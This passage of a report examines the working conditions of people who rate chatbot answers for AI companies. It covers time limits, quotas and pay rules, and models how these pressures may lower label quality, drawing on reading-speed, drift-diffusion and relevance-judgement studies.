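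Dzieza's sources in the industry also explained why time limits tighten. An AI company asks for a batch of data, sees how it affects the model, and then requests something slightly different. Each task takes longer under the new instructions, so the vendor's cost estimate is too low, and the vendor cuts pay or tries to make people work faster. Katya, a Mercor contractor who had been writing rubrics, had to start making the chatbot fail too, in the same amount of time and for $8 an hour less.

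Bianet reported on another project, where Victoria, a communications expert who uses a false name because of her contract, worked through a platform for a leading AI lab. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time for each task, and work that overran went unpaid. The number of workers also tripled, and they claimed new tasks within seconds. Her billed hours fell from 20 a week to three in total over her last two weeks, and she left after a little over two months.

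Victoria had reason to hurry, because she wasn't paid for minutes over the limit and other people claimed the remaining tasks while she finished one. Bianet doesn't name the platform or say how many minutes were cut. Victoria blames the client for the cut, but contractors rarely see who makes such decisions, and Dzieza's sources describe vendors cutting the time themselves.

A vendor can also lower the pay without changing the tasks much, as Mercor did with its work for Meta. Its Musen project had about 5,000 workers at its peak, and Business Insider reported that some of them ranked the output of different models. In November 2025 Mercor ended the project and invited the workers to join a nearly identical one at $16 an hour instead of $21. Futurism's *Short Changed* quotes the reasons in the offer email, which included "steadier task volumes" and a higher cap on hours. Someone who earned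 $420 in 20 hours on the old project would have to work more than 26 hours on the new one to earn the same amount.

### The limits side by side

| Client or vendor | Date | Limit | Penalty | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telus, checking YouTube videos | Interviews in April–July 2025 | 5 minutes | No pay for extra minutes | Unnamed worker, in AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| Outlier, grading essays | Interviews in April–July 2025 | 5 minutes on average | Not stated | Unnamed former worker, in AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
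| Outlier, some other projects | Interviews in April–July 2025 | For example, 1 hour | Task expires, no pay | Same former worker |
| Outlier, making a chatbot break its rules | Interviews in April–July 2025 | 2 hours | No pay unless it works | Same former worker |
| Mercor, writing prompts that defeat a chatbot | Reported March 2026 | 8 hours, then 5, then 3.5 | Workers report dismissals for slowness | Unnamed retail expert and other workers, in Dzieza |
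| Unnamed platform, for a leading AI lab | Reported October 2026 | Sharply cut, no figure | No pay for tasks that overran | Worker under a false name, in bianet |
| Unnamed vendor | Published November 2026 | Timed, no figure | Task passes to someone else | Named worker, Salomons |

One former worker supplied all the Outlier limits, so the table has fewer sources than rows. None of the accounts in the table cites an internal document that sets a time limit, whereas Alba's Bloomberg article cited one for Google.

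### What the vendors say

Mercor's rules look much kinder than the conditions its contractors describe. In a version from November 2026, the company promises to pay by default for all legitimate time that its tracking software records. Poor work doesn't cancel pay for hours already logged. Mercor says it removes hours only for reasons such as spam, policy violations or time spent on something else, and only after a person reviews the evidence.

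These rules are consistent with what Chris saw, because they cover hours already logged, and contractors mainly feared getting no more hours. Mercor could pay a slow contractor for every minute and still drop that person from the project the next day. But if Mercor follows the rules, its contractors are better off than the Telus worker who lost half the pay for a ten-minute review.

Mercor told Dzieza that its work is project-based and can pause or end at any time. It said many complaints came from people who expected something more like a full-time job. That is a fair response to complaints about projects ending suddenly, but it doesn't explain why the time allowed for a task was cut from eight hours to three and a half.

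Scale AI writes in *Outlier Updates to Empower Contributors* that Outlier has quadrupled its support team and tested a way for workers to ask for more explanation of the feedback on their tasks. This could help with the unclear metrics that the survey respondents complained about, but it wouldn't give anyone more time.

Several vendors also face lawsuits. Bianet reports that Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to a $12.5 million settlement over claims that, among other things, it misclassified contractors and didn't pay them for time spent in queues. The settlement doesn't establish that the claims were true, and they concern unpaid waiting more than time limits on tasks.

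### Has specialist work escaped the limits?

Some specialists describe good jobs. Dzieza met a playwright who earned $10,000 a month, and people who joined Mercor early said it treated them well and gave them human supervisors who could answer questions. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, a January 2026 reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, describes Katie Williams, a video editor who had spent about six months on Mercor projects. She had mixed feelings, mostly about training AI to do her own job.

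Bianet also describes Deniz, a consultant who spent two years on one project for the Russian technology company Yandex. Yandex pays its experts much less than Mercor or Outlier, according to bianet, but has a reputation for steadier work and strong team leaders. Deniz found the experience relatively positive until all 30 people on his team learned by email that the project was over. His story suggests that a rater may benefit more from competent managers and regular work than from a high hourly rate.

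Hourly rates vary. *The AI Training Rate Card*, published by a job board, compared advertised pay for law, medicine and finance work open to US residents in December 2026, and found $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. But an advertised rate doesn't show how many hours are available. Victoria worked three hours in her last two weeks, which would have earned her $300 at $100 an hour.

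Unpaid time lowers the effective wage too. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study which found that platform workers in the Global South were unpaid for about 34% of their working time. With that share unpaid, a nominal $20 an hour becomes about $13.

Specialists seem to have avoided the shortest limits. The retail expert's final target was three and a half hours, compared with the five minutes that raters at Telus and Outlier described, though the tasks are too different for the comparison to mean much. Specialists also usually earn more. The difference is largest at the start of a project, before the vendor knows how long the tasks take or the client changes its mind.

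When limits tighten, a lawyer or screenwriter who misses the target seems to be almost as easy to replace, in some cases, as a generalist on $14 an hour. Vendors can recruit many more professionals than they need, because contractors cost nothing while they wait for work. Confidentiality agreements also stop contractors from describing earlier projects, so years of careful rating may not help them much when they apply for the next one.

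## What does a shorter time limit do to a judgement?

A shorter time limit mostly reduces the time a rater has for checking, because they still have to read the answers. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute on average, with most people between 175 and 300. At the average speed, reading two 500-word answers takes 4 minutes and 12 seconds.

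| Reading speed (words a minute) | Time to read 1,000 words | Left from 15 minutes | Left from 10 minutes | Left from 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 min 20 s | 11 min 40 s | 6 min 40 s | 1 min 40 s |
| 238 | 4 min 12 s | 10 min 48 s | 5 min 48 s | 48 s |
| 175 | 5 min 43 s | 9 min 17 s | 4 min 17 s | Nothing |

Cutting the limit from 15 minutes to 5, a 67% reduction, leaves an average reader with 93% less time for checking. If one web search takes a minute, this reader can check ten claims in a 15-minute task, five in a 10-minute task and none in a 5-minute task.

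Only the GlobalLogic rater who described the 15-minute limit reported how long the answers were, about 500 words. The raters who described limits of ten, five or three minutes gave no word counts. If the answers they rated were short, those limits were less harsh than they appear in the table. Two 150-word answers take about 1 minute and 16 seconds to read, which would leave 3 minutes and 44 seconds of a five-minute limit.

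In other ways the table is probably too generous, because looking for mistakes can be slower than ordinary reading. Brysbaert describes old reading tests in which students had to spot a word that spoiled each paragraph, such as a flower shop in a sentence about buying shoes. With easy texts, students read about 309 words a minute. On two tests with college-level texts, the averages were 212 on one and between 130 and 154 on the other. At 130 words a minute, 1,000 words take almost eight minutes. A wrong date in a chatbot's answer may be harder to notice than the flower shop, because it fits the sentence.

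People also read more slowly in a second language, which matters for projects that recruit raters worldwide. And some tasks include writing. NVIDIA's raters had to write at least 110 words per task, which takes nearly three minutes at 40 words a minute.

Raters can save some time by skimming. Brysbaert reports an older estimate that people skim at about 450 words a minute, which would save an average reader two minutes on two 500-word answers. But people skim to pick up the main ideas of a text, and a rater who skims may miss a claim that needed checking.

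### Why a deadline hurts some comparisons more than others

People who decide faster tend to make more mistakes. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off and often explain it with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person choosing between answers A and B keeps a running total of the evidence. Evidence for A raises the total, evidence for B lowers it, and random variation moves it in either direction. The person chooses A when the total reaches an upper threshold and B when it reaches a lower one.

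The drift is the average speed at which the total moves towards the better answer. It is high if one answer is obviously better and low if the two are close. A person who expects a deadline lowers the threshold, so they decide sooner and on less evidence, but the total is more likely to reach the threshold for the worse answer first by chance.

Suppose the total starts at zero, the thresholds lie at a distance *a* on either side, the drift is *v*, and the amount of chance movement is 1. Then:

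- The probability of choosing the better answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−2*av*)).
- The average time to decide is (*a*/*v*) × tanh(*av*), where tanh is a standard function that approaches 1 as *av* grows.

Here is what happens to an easy comparison (*v* = 2) and a close one (*v* = 0.5) if a rater cuts the threshold from 3 to 1. The values are invented, and the times are in minutes.

| Comparison | Threshold | Better answer chosen | Average time |
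|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | Almost 100% | 1.5 |
| Easy | 1 | 98% | 0.5 |
| Close | 3 | 95% | 5.4 |
| Close | 1 | 73% | 0.9 |

The rater loses about two percentage points of accuracy on the easy comparison and 22 on the close one. The easy comparison offered far more evidence than the rater needed, so the rater could still usually judge it correctly without most of that evidence.

In fact-heavy comparisons, the drift can be zero until the rater looks something up. This happens if two fluent answers about Spain's football titles differ by one date and the rater doesn't know it. If the deadline leaves no time to search, the rater has a 50% chance of choosing correctly, whatever the threshold.

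Accuracy can also fall below 50% if the wrong answer is longer and sounds more certain, and the rater takes this as evidence that it is right. The drift is then negative. With a drift of −0.5, the rater chooses correctly 27% of the time with the low threshold and only 5% with the high one. Thinking for longer makes this rater wrong more often, because more time improves a label only if the rater uses it to find something out.

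The model describes rating work imperfectly. Psychologists use it mainly for quick decisions, such as whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right, where evidence arrives steadily. A rater searching the web may instead learn nothing for three minutes and then open a page that settles the matter. Accuracy may therefore not fall smoothly as a company shortens the limit. Cutting it from 15 minutes to 12 could leave accuracy unchanged if a five-minute search still fits, but cutting one more minute could lower accuracy a great deal if the search no longer fits.

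### Experiments in which a short limit did little harm

Researchers who study search engines have tested time limits directly. To measure how good a search engine is, they need people to judge whether documents are relevant to a topic, and these judgements are cheaper if people can make them quickly.

For *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* (2016), Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues paid workers on CrowdFlower, a platform for small online tasks, to judge documents under different time limits. They found that the limits cut costs and improved the judgements, with quality highest at 25 to 30 seconds per document. If a similar result held for chatbot answers, the raters' complaints about label quality would be much less convincing.

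Maddalena's doctoral thesis, *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, describes four experiments. In the first, workers in the United States and India could take as long as they liked over each document. The second gave workers 30 seconds for the first two documents, then 15, 7 and finally 3 seconds for later pairs. The third reused the documents from the first, with a limit of either 15 or 30 seconds. When the time was up, the document disappeared, but the worker could still answer.

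Maddalena compared the workers' labels with those of expert assessors, who had sorted the documents into four levels of relevance. In the scores below, 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Documents | Time limit | US workers | Indian workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | None | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| First set | 30 seconds | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| First set | 15 seconds | 0.49 | 0.50 |
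| Second set | 30 seconds | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Second set | 15 seconds | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Second set | 7 seconds | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Second set | 3 seconds | 0.39 | 0.35 |

Against the first set of expert labels, a 15-second limit made almost no difference to scores compared with no limit. US workers scored 0.01 lower and Indian workers 0.03 higher. The evidence that limits improve quality comes more from a second set of expert labels, which marked documents only as relevant or irrelevant. Against those labels, 15 seconds gave significantly better results than 30.

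Without a limit, half of the workers spent 13 seconds or less on a document, and about 80% took less than 35 seconds. A 30-second limit therefore left most people's work unchanged and mainly cut short the long pauses. Maddalena suspected that workers who took more than 30 seconds were doing something else at the same time. If so, a limit could improve quality by making them pay attention, even if working faster doesn't itself improve anyone's judgement.

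When the limit did interrupt the work, quality was usually lower. US workers scored 0.52 with a 15-second limit and 0.39 with a three-second limit, when many answered after the document had vanished. Everyone started with 30 seconds and finished with three, which complicates the comparison. Workers were still learning the task on the first documents, which may explain why scores in the second set look worse at 30 seconds than at 15.

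In the fourth experiment, Maddalena tested how best to divide a fixed amount of paid time. She bought 150 seconds of work for each document and divided it in ten ways, from 25 workers with 6 seconds each to 3 workers with 50 seconds each. This time workers could not move on early. Quality peaked at 25 to 30 seconds per worker, but 25 US workers with 6 seconds each scored 0.54, the same as 6 workers with 25 seconds each. One would expect this if hurried workers' errors are partly random, because a majority vote can remove random errors.

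Results were noticeably worse for two topics, ultraviolet damage to the eyes and carbon monoxide poisoning. Both are technical and came with strict rules about what counted as relevant. Maddalena concluded that time limits may suit general topics better than technical or scientific ones. The experiment covered only five topics, so the evidence is weak, but it fits the raters' complaints.

A better-controlled experiment with similar documents also found little effect. Rahbariasl (2018), in *The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior*, recruited 48 people, nearly all students. Each judged 120 documents from a New York Times collection, with 15, 30 or 60 seconds per document. Half of the time they saw the whole document, and otherwise only the paragraph that software had picked as most relevant. The order of the limits and topics varied between participants,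 so practice could not favour one limit as it could in Maddalena's second experiment.

| Text shown | 15 seconds | 30 seconds | 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document | 69% correct | 70% | 72% |
| One paragraph | 72% | 71% | 73% |
| Both | 70% | 70% | 72% |

Half of the documents were relevant, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was about two percentage points higher with four times as much time, but the difference was not statistically significant. A study of this size could easily fail to detect a real loss of two points, which would mean 2,000 more mistakes in a batch of 100,000 labels. But a large loss of quality is hard to reconcile with these results.

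Rahbariasl also describes an older study by Wang (2011), in which eight students judged documents for legal cases at speeds of 13 to 83 an hour. Wang found no overall link between speed and accuracy. However, those students chose their own pace and could work quickly when a document was easy, so the finding may not apply to people who hurry because time is running out.

### How similar is checking a chatbot's answer?

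At 238 words a minute, a person reads about 60 words in 15 seconds. Rahbariasl's participants couldn't have read much of a long article under the shortest limit, yet they did almost as well as with a full minute. A few sentences are often enough to show that an article is about black bear attacks or railway accidents. Participants who saw one paragraph also did at least as well as those who saw the whole document.

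Factual checking works differently. A 500-word answer about bladder cancer may be accurate except for one wrong dose. A paragraph picked out by software would help only if it contained that dose. The rater needs information from outside the text, whereas the students had everything they needed on the screen. A pairwise comparison also doubles the reading.

The consequences of running over time also differed. Maddalena's and Rahbariasl's participants could no longer see the document but could still record a judgement. Some raters for AI companies describe lockouts, unpaid minutes or losing the task. The experiments measured the effect of having less time to look at a text, without the worry about money.

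Still, parts of the raters' work resemble the search experiments. Deciding whether a text contains graphic violence, whether a response is in the requested language or whether it answers the question at all often requires reading only a few sentences. A tight limit may do little harm to such tasks and could even help raters concentrate. Rachael Sawyer's ten minutes for a moderation task may have been enough for an accurate label, whatever the work's other effects on her. These results also make Google's argument that some raters were judging tone rather than accuracy more persuasive.

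The search experiments are therefore good evidence that short limits don't always ruin labels, but weak evidence about long answers whose quality depends on facts, because the experiments used different documents, a different question and a different source for the right answer.

A company could test those answers directly at modest cost. It could give specialists plenty of time to establish which answer is better in each of 300 pairs, then randomly give ordinary raters 5, 10 or 15 minutes per pair. The pairs should include easy ones, close ones, and ones in which the more impressive answer is wrong. If accuracy fell only on the pairs with an impressive wrong answer, the average could look fine while the company trained its chatbot to give impressive but wrong answers. The usual pay rules would need to apply, since a limit without a penalty might change the raters' behaviour much less.

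### What raters go by when they can't check

A rater who has no time to check the facts still has to choose, and some features of an answer take only seconds to notice. The rater can see how long the answer is before reading it. Headings and numbered lists make it look organised, and a confident tone suggests that the writer knew the subject.

These cues can be useful, since a longer answer often covers more and people sometimes sound confident because they know the subject. But a chatbot can produce a tidy and confident answer whether or not its facts are right, so the preference for assertive answers that Kaufmann and colleagues describe can mislead.

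Agreement with the user is another cue. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) summarises an analysis of existing preference data by Sharma and colleagues, which found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's views. An answer that agrees with the user feels right, and finding out that the user was mistaken takes longer.

These findings show that people reward assertiveness and agreement, but not that they do so more under a short time limit. It is reasonable to infer that they do, because raters can still see these cues when they have no time to check, but a rater with 30 minutes may rely on them too.

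If the inference is right, the effect on a set of labels could be large and hard to see. Suppose that in 70% of pairs the more polished answer is also the correct one. A rater who checks a pair gets it right 95% of the time, and one who doesn't picks the more polished answer. Now compare raters who check 80% of pairs with hurried raters who check 20%.

| | Check 80% of pairs | Check 20% of pairs |
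|---|---|---|
| Correct, all pairs | 90% | 75% |
| Correct, pairs where the polished answer is wrong | 76% | 19% |
| Two raters agree, all pairs | 84% | 89% |
| Majority of three correct, pairs where the polished answer is wrong | 85% | 9% |

Raters with a shorter time limit are less accurate but agree with each other more often. They judge answers by polish, which looks the same to everyone, while raters with more time check answers by searching, which works for some raters and not for others. A manager who tracked only the agreement rate would wrongly conclude that the shorter limit had improved the work.

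When raters are hurried, voting also stops helping on the pairs where it matters most, those where the polished answer is wrong. Three careful raters together do better than one on these pairs, but three hurried raters do worse than one because their mistakes are systematic. In Maddalena's fourth experiment, by contrast, 25 rushed workers could make up for each other's errors.

The percentages are invented, and the result depends on how often the more polished answer is also the correct one. If it were correct in 95% of pairs, hurried raters would be right about as often as careful ones, and checking would be a poor use of money. That could be true of simple questions that a modern chatbot nearly always answers correctly, but it's less likely with prompts that specialists have written to make a chatbot fail.

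### Do ratings reflect preferences at all?

A label can also be poor because the rater had no real opinion to record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a machine-learning conference paper, that this is true of many ratings used to train chatbots. They draw on sixty years of survey research, in which people often answered questions without having a settled view and gave different answers when asked again.

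Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same pattern in two public datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, they scored how harmful a prompt was from 0 to 100. The researchers looked for pairs of very similar items rated by the same person and counted the scores as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. This happened in 136 of 683 pairs (20%) in PRISM and 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

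The PRISM figure includes many pairs that may not be mistakes. The search matched prompts, and in about half of the 136 inconsistent pairs the chatbot had given different answers to the same prompt, which can deserve different scores. After the researchers removed those pairs and kept only answers from the same chatbot, 44 cases remained.

Some of the 44 are striking. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 89 once and 15 another time to the same accurate explanation of the rules for burying a geocache (a container that hobbyists hide for others to find). In a third case, the rater gave 47 and later 1 to a reply that only repeated the user's prompt.

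Time pressure could explain the third case, since a rater who reads properly should notice that the chatbot only echoed the question. It explains the greeting less convincingly, because the greeting takes two seconds to read. The rater probably didn't know what distinguishes a 50-point greeting from a 100-point one, and another ten minutes wouldn't have helped. Ziegler and colleagues chose comparisons over scores partly because of this kind of inconsistency.

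Ghafouri and colleagues classified the 44 cases by likely cause, which involved their own judgement, and attributed 25 to the absence of any real preference. The 44 cases were selected for being inconsistent, so they can't show how common such ratings are.

PluriHarms gives better evidence that wording matters. Three pairs of prompts asked for essentially the same thing in different words. Raters scored the two versions within 15 points 71% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One rater scored a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 for harm in one wording and 0 in the other. A rater who reacts to the wording rather than the meaning is relying on a surface cue of the kind described above. Three pairs are too few, though, to show how often this happens.

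The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on average, which is the most worrying result for averaging. Leaving out very inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistent ratings lean towards leniency and are not just random noise.

A simpler possibility is that some raters click carelessly. If most of the prompts really are harmful, careful raters will give them high scores, while people who click at random across the scale will have a lower average and could pull the overall scores down. Someone who marked every prompt 100 would probably count as both consistent and severe. Carelessness would still be a problem for anyone who uses the scores, but it would need a different remedy. The researchers report that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention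 checks, which suggests that carelessness isn't the whole explanation.

Ghafouri and colleagues assert, but do not show, that "time pressure encourages snap judgments". Their main comparisons are between the scores each person gave to similar items, not between people with different time limits. They also say it is an open question whether filtering out inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

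### How a shared deadline could tilt the average

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters under sustained strain, for example after hours of distressing material, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate sympathy over answers that move on to advice. If many raters work under the same strain, their preferences may shift in the same direction. Their suggestion concerns distress, but the same reasoning applies to any condition that raters share, including a time limit.

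Suppose raters normally choose answer A half the time, strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose it, and 20% of the labels come from strained raters. The overall share for A then rises by 0.20 × 15 = 3 points, to 53%. Buying ten times as many labels under the same conditions would make the estimate of 53% more precise but would not bring it back to 50%.

A time limit could work the same way. If half of a company's labels came from tasks with a very short limit, and that limit made raters 10 percentage points more likely to choose the longer answer, the share of all labels favoring the longer answer would rise by 5 points. Nobody has measured the size of this effect, and it could be close to zero for easy tasks.

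Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also calculate how much information a company loses if raters in the same group tend to make similar judgements. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the labels are only as informative as those of about 48 independent raters. They assumed this correlation for illustration, and say that nobody has directly measured it among raters who train chatbots. The loss of information is separate from the tilt, because even completely independent raters would produce the 53% if the same share of them worked under strain.

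The paper contains no data from raters. It presents a hypothesis, illustrative calculations and a plan for a pilot study of three versions of a publicly available model. The pilot would test whether the authors can reliably measure sympathy and similar features in chatbot answers. They acknowledge that it couldn't show that strained raters caused those features. Their evidence for strain comes mostly from content moderation, and they say direct evidence about people who rank chatbot answers is limited.

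The proposal is more useful as a guide to what companies could look for in their own records. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest checking whether raters' choices drift during a session or change suddenly after a new vendor policy. GlobalLogic's cut from 30 minutes to 15 would be a good change to check. If raters began to choose the longer or more confident answer more often that week, and the prompts, guidelines and chatbot stayed the same, the shorter limit would be the most likely cause. If their choices didn't change, they might already have been relying on those cues when they had 30 minutes.

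## What do quotas and pay rules lead raters to do?

A time limit caps the care a rater can give to one task. A quota sets how many tasks the rater has to finish in an hour or a day, and the easiest way to meet it is to take less care over all of them. Rachael Sawyer faced both at GlobalLogic, where she had dozens of tasks a day and ten minutes for each, according to the Guardian passage quoted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*.

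Suppose the timer allowed ten minutes per task, but the quota was 60 tasks in an eight-hour day, or an average of eight minutes each. A rater who used the full ten minutes on each of the first 36 tasks would stay within the time limit but have only two hours left for the other 24, or five minutes each. A vendor that records when each label comes in could look for this pattern.

A quota puts little pressure on fast raters who are paid by the hour. Someone who meets a quota of 60 tasks by three o'clock earns nothing extra for doing another and can slow down. Slow raters, including those who are slow because they check things, feel the pressure all day. Pay per task gives everyone a reason to hurry all day.

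### Why effort moves to what the vendor counts

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains what happens when an employer can measure one part of a job but not another. In one example, a factory worker earns a fixed amount per item. If volume is easy to measure and quality isn't, the worker may produce more at the expense of quality.

Their model can be applied to rating. A rater divides attention between checking answers, *t*₁, which the vendor can't see, and finishing tasks, *t*₂, which it counts. The model assumes that:

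- Both kinds of work are equally tiring, so only the total, *t*₁ + *t*₂, matters to the rater.
- The rater doesn't mind working up to a certain total. Beyond that, more work is unpleasant.
- Pay is a fixed amount plus *α* for each unit of measured output.
- Output without any checking is worthless.

If *α* is above zero, the rater earns extra for finishing tasks but not for checking them, so the rater stops checking and the vendor gets worthless labels. If *α* is zero, neither activity earns extra, so the rater has no reason to object when the vendor asks for a certain amount of checking. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that under these assumptions a fixed wage is the best pay rule of this form, even for a worker who doesn't mind an unpredictable income.

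GlobalLogic's hourly wage looks like the fixed wage in the model. But if raters can lose their jobs for missing a quota, they have more reason to finish tasks than to recheck their work, at least until they reach the quota.

The last assumption is too strong for rating. A rater who checks nothing can still reject gibberish, and the more polished of two answers is often the correct one. A company might reasonably accept some loss of care in return for more labels. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show more generally, without assuming that unchecked work is worthless, that the harder one part of a job is to measure, the weaker the rewards should be for other parts that compete with it for attention. They note that manufacturers who pay per item often monitor quality carefully.

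Real workers also sometimes care about quality. Mao, Kamar and colleagues (2013), in *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to look for signs of planets in graphs of starlight. They could stop at any time, and a significant percentage said they stopped because they worried about the quality of their work. Some raters will probably keep checking even when it costs them money, so the model describes a temptation better than it predicts what everyone will do.

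### Answers that are merely good enough

Raters who take less care can settle for an answer that is good enough, rather than guess blindly, when the best answer would take a lot of thought. Survey researchers call this satisficing. In the milder form, people still think about the question but search their memory less thoroughly, while in the stronger form they skip the search altogether. People who satisfice may choose the first option that seems reasonable, agree with whatever statement is in front of them, or give the same score to several different things. Satisficing is more likely when the question is hard or the person is less able or less motivated to answer it.

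A rater scoring two chatbot answers can take similar shortcuts. The rater might find the first answer reasonable and prefer it after only glancing at the second, or give both answers a 4 on every quality. Some of these habits are easy to detect. If software shows the answers in random order, a rater who prefers the first one 70% of the time over hundreds of tasks is probably not reading the second one properly.

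A quota gives raters a reason to satisfice, and an unfamiliar subject makes the best answer harder to find, so one would expect the most satisficing when raters face both. However, raters may lose pay or work for a poor answer, while survey respondents usually lose nothing. How much that threat deters satisficing depends on the chance of getting caught.

### When hurrying pays better than care

Suppose a vendor pays $5 per task. A rater who works carefully and spends ten minutes on each task earns $30 an hour, while one who rushes through each task in three minutes earns $100 an hour.

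The vendor has an expert audit 5% of tasks. Hurried work fails 30% of these audits, and careful work never fails. A hurried rater averages one audit an hour and so fails 0.3 audits an hour. Hurrying earns the rater an extra $70 an hour, so careful work pays better only if each failure costs the rater more than $70 / 0.3, or about $233.

Refusing to pay for the failed task would cost the hurried rater an average of only $1.50 an hour. More audits, or better ones, would reduce the penalty that the vendor needs:

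| Share of tasks audited | Penalty needed if hurried work fails 30% of audits | Penalty needed if it fails 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $233 | $117 |
| 20% | $58 | $29 |
| 100% | $12 | $6 |

Even if the vendor audited every task, to deter rushing the penalty would have to exceed the $5 the task pays, because a hurried rater can do several other tasks in the time a careful rater spends on one.

A suspension could easily cost a rater $233, since someone who works 20 careful hours a week at $30 an hour would lose $600 from a one-week suspension. But the threat deters only raters who expect more work. Victoria, the communications expert who spoke to bianet, had only three hours of work in her last two weeks, worth $90 at $30 an hour. A vendor therefore weakens its own penalties when it keeps raters unsure whether they will have work next week.

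The example also assumes that careful work never fails, which is unrealistic when raters compare answers by preference. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, argue that expert checks work poorly here because careful people can legitimately disagree. In their model, a rater either does a task carefully or flips a coin.

Suppose a careful rater agrees with the expert 77% of the time, the rate at which labellers and researchers agreed on summaries in 2020. A rater who is careful on half of the tasks and flips a coin on the rest would agree about 64% of the time. If the vendor audits 20 of each rater's tasks and requires agreement on at least 14, about 16% of the careful raters will fail and 36% of those who flip a coin on half of their tasks will pass. If the vendor audits 5% of tasks, a rater would have to complete about 400 to get those 20 results.

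A penalty large enough to deter hurried work could therefore fall on many careful people. If they notice colleagues losing work at random, they may conclude that care doesn't protect them. More audits per rater would reduce the problem, but they cost money.

Liu and colleagues also compare two ways of linking pay to audit results: a bonus for reaching a pass mark, and pay that rises steadily with the rater's score. Under both, the company loses something because it can't observe care directly. In their model, four times as many audits cut this loss by about three-quarters if pay rises steadily, but by only a little more than half with a pass mark. This is a mathematical result about what happens as the number of audits grows, so a vendor can't use it to estimate how often its raters are careless.

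### Why hourly staff might hurry

Hurrying doesn't raise an hourly rater's pay. A generalist at GlobalLogic who starts at $16 an hour earns the same whether they finish six tasks or 20 in that hour. The main penalty is dismissal, which can result from either slow or bad work.

Suppose a careful rater misses the quota and has a 20% chance of losing the job this month, while a hurried rater meets the quota and has a 5% chance of losing the job because of mistakes. If the job is worth $2,000 to the rater, the expected loss is $400 from working carefully and $100 from hurrying. A raise that makes the job worth $4,000 doubles these losses to $800 and $200, so working carefully still carries four times the expected loss of hurrying.

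A bigger penalty can make careful work worthwhile for someone who earns $5 per task, because the penalty applies only to bad work. For the hourly rater in this example, the vendor would instead have to change the risks by lowering the quota or catching more mistakes. Content moderators at GlobalLogic had to stay 97% accurate, and a standard like that could make hurrying riskier than missing a quota if GlobalLogic checked enough of their work.

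The pay rule also determines who gains financially when a rater hurries. At $5 per task, a label costs the vendor $5 whether it takes ten minutes or three, so the rater has a reason to hurry even if no manager asks for it. At $16 an hour, a ten-minute label costs $2.67 in wages and a three-minute one costs 80 cents, so the vendor has a reason to ask raters to hurry.

Some raters won't be able to meet both the quota and the quality standard in their paid hours. They could leave, work unpaid hours as Chris did at Mercor, or let a chatbot do some of the work.

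### Raters who use AI or choose at random

In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, published by the news site 404 Media on 22 September, Cox (2026) reported that several contractors working on OpenAI's models had been fired for using AI. He spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents. According to one document, a project can involve more than 10,000 contractors.

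Two of the three said that people had been fired or "offboarded" for using AI. One said it happened all the time and that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. Another contractor admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. They told Cox they "just needed a little boost" and had felt no joy in the work.

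Two of Cox's sources worked for Mercor. The company told him that its contracts strictly prohibit using chatbots to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

The internal rules for reviewers, who check other contractors' work, suggest that AI use is hard to prove:

- Reviewers must not use AI-detection software, which the document calls unreliable.
- They must not use AI themselves to review work or write comments. This includes the writing assistant Grammarly and AI translation.
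- They must judge the overall pattern of someone's work and not a single clue.
- They must not tell contractors why they suspect AI, because that would make it easier to hide.

Contractors told Cox that the signs of chatbot use include repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and finishing very quickly. A rater on a timed project may therefore get into trouble for working too slowly or too fast. Speed is also a poor clue if a rater is trying to avoid detection, because they can get an answer from a chatbot in 20 seconds and wait eight minutes before submitting it, and on hourly pay they would be paid for the wait.

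Chatbots also make written explanations less useful as proof of effort. A chatbot can take just seconds to write the kind of comments that NVIDIA required from its raters, whichever answer they chose.

Cox's report doesn't establish how common AI use is. If a vendor removes 500 of 10,000 contractors, those 500 might be everyone who was using AI, or a tenth of the 5,000 who were. "Tons" is one person's impression, and people who write about suspected cases on a work chat service hear about more of them than others do.

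How much AI use harms a label depends on the task. On a question about chemotherapy, a chatbot's choice may be more accurate than a hurried layperson's. But if many raters ask the same chatbot, they will share its mistakes, which is systematic error. Agreement between the raters could also rise, making the labels look better. OpenAI would be paying for human judgements of ChatGPT and getting some from ChatGPT or a similar system.

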